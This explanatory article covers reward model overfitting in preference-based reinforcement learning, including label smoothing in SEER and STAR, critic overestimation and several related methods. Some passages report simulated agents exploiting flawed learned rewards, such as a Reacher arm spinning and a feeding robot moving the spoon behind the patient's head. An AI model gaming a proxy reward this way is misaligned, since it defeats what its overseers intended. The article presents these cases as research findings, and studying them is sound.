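# Reward model overfitting in preference-based reinforcement learning, and how label smoothing and conservative value estimates save human feedback

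## How an agent is trained from human comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect more numerical reward. Usually a designer writes the rule that sets the reward at each moment. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. A neural network, the reward model, fits a reward function to these labels, and the agent trains on the fitted rewards.

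Labels take human time to produce. When there are few of them, the reward model overfits, fitting the clips it has seen but misjudging others, and the agent's training then amplifies the errors. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed SEER, which smooths the preference labels and keeps the agent close to behaviour that its stored experience supports. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a successor by the same eight authors and one more, kept both methods and gave the smoothing a new derivation.

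One reason to train agents from human comparisons is that reward rules are hard to write. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on the benchmark's hand-written reward, and it earned top scores while walking on one leg. When they trained it on 200 human comparisons instead, it used both legs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent absolute scores.

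That 2017 paper, by Christiano and colleagues, is the usual starting point for the modern method. It applied the method to deep neural networks and needed human judgments on less than 1% of the agent's experience. The idea is older, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. The better-known term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" overlaps heavily with preference-based reinforcement learning, but the survey treats it as broader because it also covers corrections, numerical ratings and comments in ordinary language.

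### States, actions and values

A common test task is to train a simulated cheetah to run. The cheetah is a flat, two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane. It comes from *DeepMind Control Suite*, a set of physics tasks published by Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still uses it. At each time step the agent receives the state, here 17 numbers describing the body's position and motion, and outputs an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training changes the policy.

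The benchmark's true reward, which preference-based methods hide from the agent, is the cheetah's forward speed in metres per second divided by 10, limited to between 0 and 1 at each step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a cheetah that ran at 10 m/s throughout would score 1,000.

During training the agent works with a slightly different sum, called the return. The return from a given moment is the total of all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. Lee and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For a cheetah cruising at 5 m/s, with a reward of 0.5 at every step, the action value is 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. The action value also equals the immediate reward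 plus γ times the action value at the next step, a recursion that nearly everything later depends on. For the cruising cheetah, this gives 0.5 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.

### The training loop

Many later methods, including SEER and STAR, build on PEBBLE's version of the loop. Before collecting any human comparisons, Lee and colleagues let the agent explore for 10,000 steps, because an untrained cheetah only flails and a judge has no basis for choosing between two clips of flailing. During this phase, the agent receives an artificial reward for novelty, the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far. The agent's movements become more varied, so the first comparisons carry more information.

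Next, the algorithm picks pairs of segments, which are short runs of states and actions. In PEBBLE's locomotion tasks, each segment was 50 steps long, and human judges watched it as a one-second video. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. They chose the shortest length at which people no longer spent most of their time working out what they were seeing.

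The standard way to choose which pairs to show a person is to train several reward models, usually three, from different random weights and pick pairs on which they disagree. If the three models put the chance that the first clip wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, a label will be informative; if they put it at 0.91, 0.90 and 0.92, it probably won't be. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to show and kept those with the highest variance across the models' predictions. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than random choice. Lee and colleagues saw gains from uncertainty-based selection on a four-legged walking task but none on the cheetah. SEER, STAR and the online methods they compete with all select queries by disagreement, so the selection method can't explain the differences between them.

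The judge then labels the pair (1, 0) if the first segment is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) if they are equally good. A pair that the judge cannot compare is discarded. For the cheetah, Christiano and colleagues gave a one-line instruction that the robot should move to the right as fast as possible.

Fitting the reward model to these answers takes an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Add up the learned rewards r̂ over each segment and take the difference, the reward gap. The probability that the judge prefers segment 0 is then the sigmoid of the gap:

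$$P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) - \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)$$

Chess ratings work in the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the difference between two players' Elo points gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for a label (y₀, y₁) is

$$L = -\,y_0 \log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] - y_1 \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]$$

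Suppose the cheetah runs at 6 m/s in the first clip and 4 m/s in the second, and the judge answers (1, 0). Early in training, the reward model might give the first clip 0.05 per step and the second 0.03. Over 50 steps, the rewards sum to 2.5 and 1.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. The loss would have been 1.31 if the judge had preferred the slower clip, and 0.81 if the judge had called a tie. Each training step on the actual label slightly raises the first clip's rewards and lowers the second's. When the gap reaches 3, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05.

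The fit depends only on differences in reward between segments. Adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction when the segments have equal length, so the data do not determine the zero point of the learned reward. Each label also covers a whole segment. If the cheetah stumbles for ten steps and sprints for forty, the label does not show which steps led to it, a limitation that Bai and colleagues acknowledge for SEER. The network has to infer this from comparisons of many segments, and with few labels it may do so incorrectly.

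To keep the fit stable, Lee and colleagues passed each reward model's output through a tanh function, which holds every per-step reward between −1 and 1. SEER and STAR do the same with their three reward models. This loose bound still allows the total rewards of two 50-step segments to differ by up to 100.

The agent keeps its past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a store called the replay memory. After updating the reward model, PEBBLE recomputes all the stored rewards, which came from the old model. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy training, in which the agent learns only from fresh behaviour, because such methods cope better with a reward function that keeps changing. However, these methods need a lot of experience. Relabelling the stored rewards let Lee and colleagues switch to off-policy training, which reuses old experience many times. In their tests on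 the four-legged walker, relabelling improved performance significantly.

The reward model also scores a lot of behaviour that no judge has seen. SEER's replay memory holds a million transitions. A hundred comparisons, each between two 50-step segments, cover at most 10,000 of them, or 1%.

The agent trains on the relabelled store and gathers new behaviour with its improved policy, and then the cycle repeats. PEBBLE's cheetah runs collected 140 comparisons every 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes, for a total of 1,400. Spreading the labels out matters because the agent keeps reaching states that earlier labels didn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys.

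### How the agent uses action values

Most off-policy methods of this kind are actor-critic methods, which train two kinds of network together. The critic estimates action values, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with high estimates. PEBBLE uses Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random so it keeps exploring. For tasks with continuous actions, such as the cheetah's, SEER and STAR use Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3).

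The critic learns from the recursion above. For each stored transition TD3 computes a target,

$$y = \hat r(s, a) + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s', a'),\; Q_2(s', a')\big), \qquad a' = \pi(s') + \text{noise}$$

and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards y. Here s′ is the next state and π is the policy; slowly updated copies of the networks supply the right-hand side, so that the target does not jump about. There are two critics, and TD3 takes the lower of their two estimates because a single critic tends to err on the high side. It also updates the actor less often than the critics.

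Human preferences enter this formula only through r̂(s, a). Any error in that term carries over to the target and, through the recursion, to the values of earlier states. The action a′ can also introduce error. The current policy chooses it, and if the agent has never tried that action in the next state, the critic's value for it is a guess. The conservative value estimate in SEER and STAR avoids this guess by considering only next actions stored in the replay memory.

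### Scripted teachers and label budgets

In most published results in this field, a scripted teacher replaces the human judge during training. The teacher is a short program with access to the task's true reward. It adds up that reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, gives two reasons for using a scripted teacher. Human answers are too slow for testing many algorithms, and a person's real reward function is unknown, so it can't be used to evaluate the trained agent. With a scripted teacher, the experimenter can measure the agent's true return directly.

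A perfect scripted teacher is convenient but unrealistic. It labels a cheetah running at 5.01 m/s as better than one at 5.00 m/s, and records the same (1, 0) as it would for 6 m/s against 4 m/s. B-Pref therefore includes flawed teachers as well. One flips 10% of its answers, another chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, a third gives more weight to the end of the clip, and others declare ties or skip pairs. PEBBLE did fairly well with teachers whose labels were correct, including those that declared ties or skipped pairs, but often did poorly with the two that could give wrong labels.

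It is less clear how much worse human labels are than scripted ones. On eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as useful as scripted ones and equally useful. Human labels were better on a four-legged "ant", apparently because the judges had instructions to favour an upright robot. But each human result came from a single run, and one of the authors did the judging for the cheetah.

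Feedback efficiency is how few preference labels a method needs to reach a given level of true performance. Researchers fix a label budget, train each method on it, and divide the agent's true return by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. B-Pref calls this ratio the normalised return, and measuring it at several budgets shows how quickly it approaches 1. Lee and colleagues matched SAC trained on the true reward using 1,400 labels on the cheetah and two other locomotion tasks, while their reimplementation of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward counterpart even with 2,100. SEER and STAR use much smaller budgets on some tasks, such as 100 labels for the running cheetah. They use 1,000 for the four-legged walker and 4,000 for a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole.

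These labels take people little time to give. Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent three to five seconds on an average comparison, so 1,400 labels take between one and two hours and 100 labels take under ten minutes. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for a video game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion holds for a single training run with judges who need no expertise, but it is less persuasive when the judge is a specialist or when an engineer has to train the agent many times, since each run produces new behaviour to compare.

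In their online benchmark comparisons, where the agent gathers its own experience, SEER and STAR both use a scripted teacher whose labels follow the true reward. Because this teacher makes no mistakes, any gains from label smoothing there do not come from correcting human error. The offline experiments, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset, use preferences that people had already given for an earlier study. For STAR, Bai and colleagues also taught simulated robots four new behaviours, including a backflip and a high jump by a cheetah robot, using 50 new human comparisons for each.

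## Why a reward model overfits a small set of comparisons

When a judge prefers the first of two segments, only one term of the cross-entropy loss remains, and it depends on nothing but the reward gap Δ:

$$L(\Delta) = \log(1 + e^{-\Delta}), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

The derivative is negative at every gap, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Training therefore keeps widening the gap even after the reward model ranks a pair correctly. If some reward function ranks every labelled pair correctly, doubling all its rewards doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair. Doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite reward function fits the labels best.

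Bai and colleagues use this argument to justify STAR's label smoothing. In their derivation, the preferred segment's total reward stays constant while the rejected segment's total falls to minus infinity. The preferred segment's total could just as well rise to plus infinity, because the labels determine only the gap between the two totals.

Disagreement among judges should keep the reward gap between two options finite, but a small sample can hide that disagreement. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider two options of which people prefer one 80% of the time. The correct gap is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. But three independent labels would all favour the better option about half the time, and the best fit to those three labels is an infinite gap. Preference-based reinforcement learning usually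 collects one label per pair, so every pair that isn't a tie looks unanimous.

With a perfect scripted teacher, more labels would not help either. If one cheetah runs at 5.01 m/s and another at 5.00 m/s, their true rewards over 50 steps differ by 0.05, and a judge who followed the Bradley-Terry model would pick the faster one 51% of the time. The scripted teacher picks it every time, which the model can match only if the reward gap is infinite.

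The tanh bound on each step's reward limits the gap to 100, which is too loose to keep the model from becoming almost certain. An average difference of just 0.2 per step produces a gap of 10, which corresponds to odds of 22,000 to 1 against the opposite answer and a loss of about 0.00005. Widening the gap from 10 to 100 could reduce the loss by at most another 0.00005.

Training pushes the gap towards infinity, but other things limit it in practice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that people regularise reward models during training, for example by penalising large weights or stopping early, which keeps the fitted rewards well short of their theoretical optimum.

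A wide gap between two clips' predicted rewards is not an error in itself, since multiplying a correct reward function by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. But the network can widen the gap using anything that differs between the clips, and doing so keeps lowering the loss even after the ranking is correct. Most accidental differences cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but many remain when there are only a hundred.

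### One unlucky answer

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a very small example in which the unbounded gap leads to a bad decision. In this three-armed bandit, the agent chooses one of three options ("arms") and collects its reward, with no states or later steps. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of arm 1 with arm 2, but only one of arm 1 with arm 3. Judges answer with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so they prefer arm 1 to either of the others 73% of the time.

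With the thousand comparisons, the estimate of the first gap will usually be within about 0.15 of the true value, 1. The single comparison makes the estimate of the other gap infinite, with a sign that depends on the answer. The answer favours arm 1 with probability 0.73, in which case the fitted rewards exaggerate its lead over arm 3 but still rank the right arm first. With probability 0.27 the answer favours arm 3, and an agent that maximises the fitted rewards then chooses arm 3 and gets no reward.

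Their Theorem 2.2 extends this to any number of comparisons n above 500. For each such n, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted rewards have an expected loss on new comparisons that exceeds the loss of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, each comparison involves arms 1 and 3 with probability 1/n. The chance of getting exactly one such comparison is at least 0.36, and the chance that its answer is wrong is at least 0.26, so both happen with probability at least 0.09.

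Theorem 2.2 is consistent with more data improving the fit. For any fixed problem in which every pair has some chance of being compared, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as n grows, as Zhu and colleagues also state. In the theorem, the problem changes with n. The rare pair becomes rarer, so the data always contain about one comparison of it. The theorem shows that a large data set can still cover some pairs poorly, but it does not establish how common such pairs are.

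The "arbitrarily large" result also depends on unbounded rewards. If the gap could not exceed 100, the excess loss with n = 1,000 would be only about 0.07, since the rare pair makes up a thousandth of the comparisons. A bound would not prevent the wrong decision, though. By a corollary, the agent ends up on an arm worth 0 instead of 1 with the same probability of at least 0.09, and this only requires arm 3 to look slightly better than arm 1.

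Stopping training early avoids the mistake in this example. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all arms start with equal rewards, then after one training step each arm's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. That difference is about 460 for arm 1, about -460 for arm 2, and either 1 or -1 for arm 3, so arm 1 ranks first whichever way the single comparison went. The single comparison comes to affect the rewards as much as the thousand only with further training.

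They saw the same pattern in neural networks. When they trained language reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by a larger model, the loss on new comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data. Reward models for simulated robots are much smaller, but they are trained on the same labels far more times. Bai and colleagues list 200 reward updates with a batch size of 128, so on a task with 100 labels, each label can be used about 200 times.

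The bandit's thin coverage carries over to SEER and STAR, but the 0.27 drops out in their online benchmarks because the scripted teacher never gives a wrong answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify two factors that govern how many comparisons a learner needs: the margin between the options compared, and how well the comparisons connect the options to one another. In the bandit, one comparison connects arm 3 to the rest. In a set of 100 comparisons drawn from a large store of behaviour, a clip will rarely appear twice, so nearly every clip, like arm 3, has only one comparison connecting it to any other. The network has to connect the clips by generalising from one to another, and it can generalise from the wrong features.

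### Which steps earned the label

Because each label covers a whole segment, the loss depends only on the sum of the segment's 50 rewards, and a small increase in any of the winner's rewards lowers the loss by the same amount. Training therefore pushes up the rewards for the cheetah's stumble in a winning segment as strongly as those for its sprint.

Other comparisons can correct this. If stumbles turn up more often in losing clips, the updates that lower their reward outweigh those that raise it. But 100 labels supply only 100 constraints on as many as 10,000 step rewards, and very different reward functions satisfy them equally well. A gap of 10 between two clips may come from a lead of 0.2 on every step, or from a lead of 1 on ten steps and none on the other forty. Both give the same loss, but the agent would learn different things from them.

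Some of the ambiguity remains even with unlimited labels. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares the usual assumption, that people prefer the clip with more summed reward, with the assumption that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to optimal. An infinite and exhaustive set of comparisons provably identifies the best policies if the judges follow the regret model, but is not guaranteed to if they follow the summed-reward model. The paper also found that changes in the value of the state across a clip carry information about human preferences that the summed reward misses. People may prefer a clip because it ends with the robot well placed for what comes next, but a reward model that only adds up steps has to attribute that preference to something inside the clip.

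### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) provides the most thorough evidence on which features reward models rely on. "Causal confusion" here means that the model bases its reward on features that accompany good behaviour in the data but do not make it good. The three main tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, and two assistive tasks, in which a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm.

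For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and made it worse to varying degrees by replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. They paired every episode with every other and used the true reward to label each pair without errors. Forty episodes gave 780 comparisons, and 324 gave 52,326. The reward model was a small network with weight decay and early stopping, the standard protections against overfitting. They tested it on 1,770 comparisons of new episodes, trained a policy on it for a million steps, and averaged the results over three runs.

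| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Itch scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

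The learned rewards scored the bad policies higher than better ones, so weak policy training does not explain these failures. With the largest Reacher data set, the policy trained on the learned reward got a return of 45.0 under that reward, while the expert got 3.4. Under the true reward, the trained policy got −42.7 and the expert got −5.6.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. In the training episodes, high joint speed correlated weakly with high reward, so the model added a small reward for speed, and the policy exploited it by spinning faster than anything in the data. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the face from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

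*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a similar mix-up from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. The agent received the true reward, so perfect labels would not have prevented the error.

Accuracy on new pairs doesn't reveal this overfitting because the new pairs resemble the old ones. An arm that reaches its target differs in many ways from an arm that flails at random, so a model that relies on the wrong difference still ranks them correctly. Accuracy also depends only on which segment the model ranks higher, so a small misplaced bonus for speed goes unnoticed until a policy learns to exploit it.

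Tien and colleagues measured this directly with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the states in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the trained policy visited (0.707 against 0.598). In their experiments with imperfect judges, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models trained on less data that had 98.5% accuracy.

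Tien and colleagues say this isn't overfitting, at least with the largest data sets, where accuracy on new pairs was close to accuracy on the training pairs. With 780 comparisons, there was ordinary overfitting as well. On the itch task, accuracy fell from 97.4% on the training pairs to 86.9% on new ones. With 52,326 comparisons, the gap shrank from about ten points to under three, but the success rate hardly changed. So more labels can fix the overfitting without correcting the model's reliance on the wrong features.

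The simulated cheetah seems to be an easier case. In a version of the task that gave the reward model the forward speed as an input, training on 780 comparisons produced perfect training accuracy and 97.1% accuracy on validation pairs, but the learned reward wrongly scored the policy trained on it above the expert. With 7,140 comparisons the two scored about equally, and with 52,326 the expert scored clearly higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. A shortage of labels is the main problem on such a task, but we can't safely assume the same of a task like itch scratching.

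Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training the policy, which may make their results worse than they would be in the training loop that PEBBLE, SEER and STAR use. In that loop, the judge also compares the agent's new behaviour, and would soon see a spinning arm and vote against it. With 100 labels in total, however, the judge has few to use on such surprises.

Recent measurements for very small label sets are less direct. Bai and colleagues plotted learned and true reward over time on the running cheetah and on a task where a robot arm opens a window, each with 100 labels. Without label smoothing, which replaces the infinite target gap with a finite one, the learned reward fluctuated more and strayed further from the true reward. They also found that tasks with few labels did best with more smoothing than tasks with many, and took this as a sign that more labels reduce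 overfitting. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in kind and difficulty, which could affect how much smoothing works best.

### Limiting how much the reward model can change

Another remedy for overfitting is to give the network less freedom to fit accidents in the data. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025), in *FLoRA*, did this for robots that already have a working reward model and need to adapt to a person's taste, for example by closing a drawer from the right-hand side. They first showed that after ordinary retraining on 200 comparisons about the preferred side, the model gave high reward to only a narrow range of behaviour. The policy learned to avoid the left side of the drawer, but it could end up pushing the table instead of closing the drawer. They call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

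FLoRA freezes the original weights and adds a low-rank update, the product of two thin matrices, to each weight matrix. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ordinary retraining can change 65,536 weights. FLoRA uses a rank of 16, so the two thin matrices contain 8,192 weights in total. One of these matrices starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. The low rank limits the number of directions in which the model can then move away from that copy.

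They tested FLoRA on six simulated tasks with two label budgets each, from 20 to 400 comparisons, using a scripted teacher that answered about 10% of them wrongly. In all 12 settings, FLoRA kept a higher average return on the original task than ordinary retraining did. With 200 labels on a button-pressing task, it scored 1,044 against 210 for ordinary retraining. With 20 labels on the cheetah task, it scored 429 against 210. Limiting how far the model can move from its starting point reduces forgetting, but it can also reduce how much the model learns. In four of the 12 settings, FLoRA scored worse than ordinary retraining on the new preference. With 200 labels on the drawer task, it scored −94 against −18.

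The same caution applies to their EPIC measurement on the drawer task. FLoRA's reward function ended up 0.216 away from the original and the retrained one 0.327, which is roughly what one would expect, since FLoRA restricts change. The trials on a real four-legged robot, which had to follow a person while keeping to one side, are more persuasive. Over 20 episodes, the robot succeeded 65% of the time with FLoRA and 10% with ordinary retraining. SURF, a rival method that creates extra training data from the existing comparisons, succeeded in 75% of episodes but nearly collided in 40%, against 10% for FLoRA.

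FLoRA needs a good reward model to start from. SEER and STAR start from random weights, so they have no earlier fit to preserve and must limit overfitting through the labels.

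## How reward errors grow during policy training

Suppose a cheetah runs at a steady 5 m/s and the learned reward is 0.52 at every step instead of the true 0.50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic learns an action value of 0.52 / (1 − 0.99) = 52 instead of 50, so an error of 0.02 in the reward becomes an error of 2 in the value.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, prove that this factor of 100 is the worst case. They take a fixed policy π and let δ be the average absolute difference between the learned reward r̂ and the true reward r, over the states and actions that π encounters. The average error in the action values then satisfies

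$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho^{\pi}}\big|Q^{\pi}_{\hat r}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}_{r}(s,a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where ρ^π is the distribution of those states and actions. The proof applies the value recursion over and over. The value error at one step is at most the reward error there plus γ times the value error at the next step, which gives δ + γδ + γ²δ + ..., or δ/(1 − γ). This assumes that the states and actions one step later have the same distribution as the current ones. That is true of a cheetah in a steady run, but only roughly true of a robot arm that starts away from its target and ends on it.

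The value error reaches the limit only if all the reward errors have the same sign. If they alternated between +0.02 and −0.02, the value would be off by only about 0.01. Reward errors do damage when they favour some actions over others. If the learned reward is too high by the same amount for every action, all the values rise together and the policy still prefers the same actions, so even a value error of 2 can be harmless.

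The theorem compares exact action values, but critics only estimate these values. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar bound, ε/(1 − γ) + α, where ε is the average reward error and α is the critic's average error in estimating the values implied by the learned reward. More accurate rewards reduce only the first term.

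Both bounds average the errors over the current policy's behaviour, and training changes that behaviour. Suppose the learned reward is exact except for one kind of lurch, where it is 0.5 too high. While the cheetah lurches on one step in a hundred, δ is 0.005 and the bound on the average value error is 0.5. But the critic gives lurching a high value, so the policy does more of it. Once the cheetah lurches on every step, δ is 0.5 and the bound is 50, although the reward model has not changed.

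So a low average error on the behaviour collected so far doesn't guarantee a good policy. Regret is the true return that a policy gives up compared with the best one. Let J(π) be a policy's expected true return and Ĵ(π) its expected return under the learned reward. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the policy that maximises Ĵ. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least as large as Ĵ(π*),

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

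The regret is small if the reward model is accurate on the behaviour of both policies. But the labelled clips may not include the behaviour of one or both, just as the clips in Tien and colleagues' experiments did not include the fast spinning.

### Choosing the highest of several estimates

Estimated action values tend to be too high even when the reward is correct. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), which introduced TD3, attributes this to choosing actions by noisy estimates. Suppose three actions are each worth 50, and the critic's estimate of each is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 48 only if all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it is 52, so the highest estimate averages 51.5.

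The recursion carries this bias of 1.5 back to earlier states. If new errors of the same size arose at every step, the bias would grow to nearly 150, compared with a true value of 50. In practice it grows much less. Bai and colleagues measured overestimates of 25% and 32% for two earlier preference-based methods on the running cheetah task.

An actor-critic method never computes this maximum, because the policy only takes small steps that raise the critic's estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the bias still appears under mild assumptions. They compare the policy produced by a small step that follows the critic with one produced by a small step that follows the true values. The critic's estimate is higher for the first policy, even though the second has the higher true value. So unless the critic underestimates the second policy, it overestimates the first. They also tested this on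 two simulated robots with DDPG, the method that TD3 improves on. The average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly above the average return the policy obtained.

The noise is worst for actions the agent has never tried. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018), two DDPG agents learned to control a one-legged hopping robot from the same stream of data, but only the first agent chose the actions. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates became unstable. An agent trained on a million steps of expert behaviour soon switched to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

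The cause is known as extrapolation error. The critic's value estimate for an action unlike any in the data can be arbitrarily wrong. The estimate can be too low as easily as too high, but the policy moves towards actions whose values are too high. The recursive value update then passes those values back to states that the data cover well.

An agent that collects its own data can correct such errors. If it overestimates an action, it tries the action, stores the result, and lowers its estimate. An agent that learns only from recorded data can't test its estimates this way, which is why the second hopper did so badly.

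In preference-based learning, this correction only partly works. Trying the action shows the agent which state comes next, but the reward it stores comes from the reward model. If the learned reward for that action is too high, trying it repeatedly will not lower the estimate to its true value. Correcting the estimate requires changing the reward model, which normally means collecting new labels.

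### What the lower of two critics corrects

In the example with three actions, suppose the policy picks the action that TD3's first critic rates highest, and the second critic's errors are independent of the first's. The lower of the two estimates is then 52 with probability 7/16, when both critics err upwards on that action, and 48 otherwise. Its average is 49.75, so taking the lower estimate changes the bias from +1.5 to −0.25.

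Fujimoto and colleagues accept this underestimation because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors tend not to spread. But it can persist, and *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites three later studies that observed it in experiments.

Real critics aren't independent either, because they train on the same replay memory and towards the same targets. They therefore often make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the lower estimate would equal the higher one and the full bias of 1.5 would remain.

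Taking the lower of STAR's two critic estimates does not correct errors in the learned reward, because Bai and colleagues train both critics on the same r̂. If the cheetah's learned reward is 0.02 too high at every step, both critics converge on 52, so the lower estimate is also 52. Averaging three reward models, as earlier methods do, removes some of the error that comes from their random starting weights, but little of the error that all three learn from the same few labels.

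Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, try to detect some of these reward errors. Using a fixed offline dataset, they train several reward models on resampled labels and a separate value function on each. They lower the discount factor γ at the steps where the value functions disagree most, and values between 0.7 and 0.8 work best. If γ were 0.7 everywhere, reward errors could grow only by a factor of 3.3, but the agent would also ignore most of the future. Lowering γ only where the value functions disagree most reduces the weight of uncertain future value in the critic's estimates at those steps, while the agent still accounts for distant rewards elsewhere.

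In tests on simulated robot-arm tasks with ten labels each, lowering the discount factor beat a baseline called Preference Transformer on six of seven tasks when the comparisons were chosen at random. The score rose from 31.9 to 71.9 for picking objects from a bin and from 8.0 to 28.7 for sweeping, but two of the six gains were under two points. The method depends on disagreement among the reward models, so it misses any error they all share.

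### When the policy supplies the next clips

So far the labels have stayed fixed. In the full loop, a misled policy also produces the clips that the judge sees next.

In their paper on SEER, Bai and colleagues call the first part of this process "confirmation bias". Wrong rewards cause errors in the critic, which then cause errors in the policy. They take the term from semi-supervised learning, where one network trains on labels predicted by another. In preference-based learning, the critic trains on rewards predicted by the reward model. Ordinary reward training gives no signal about how those predictions affect the critic.

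*Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) adds such a signal by testing the critic on the labelled pairs. It puts the critic's value for the first state and action of each clip into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the summed rewards. If the judge preferred clip A, but the critic's value is 48 for the start of A and 50 for the start of B, the formula gives the judge's answer a probability of only 12%.

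They then work out which change in the rewards would improve that prediction:

1. A copy of the critic takes one training step on the current learned rewards, so the copy's weights now depend on the reward model's weights.
2. The copy predicts the preference labels, and the cross-entropy loss measures how wrong it is.
3. The chain rule gives the effect of each reward-model weight on that loss, and the reward model takes a step that lowers it.
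4. The real critic and the policy train on the revised rewards.

The reward model also keeps training on the ordinary loss, which ties its own predictions to the labels.

This test of the critic is approximate. An action value counts all the rewards the current policy would collect from that point on, while the judge saw only 50 steps, possibly from an older policy. With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, about 60% of the value comes from after the clip ends. The test also reuses the labels that trained the reward model, so it can't detect errors on behaviour that no label covers.

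Liu and colleagues report better policies than PEBBLE's when labels are few. On two tasks, the gap narrowed as they raised the number of labels from 100 to 2,000. The evidence that a more accurate critic explains this is weaker. On a walking task, their critic's mean squared error was 0.10, compared with 0.12 for PEBBLE and 0.07 for an agent with the true reward. On a door-opening task, the errors were 0.48, 0.52 and 0.45, respectively. These reductions in error relative to PEBBLE are smaller than the variation between runs.

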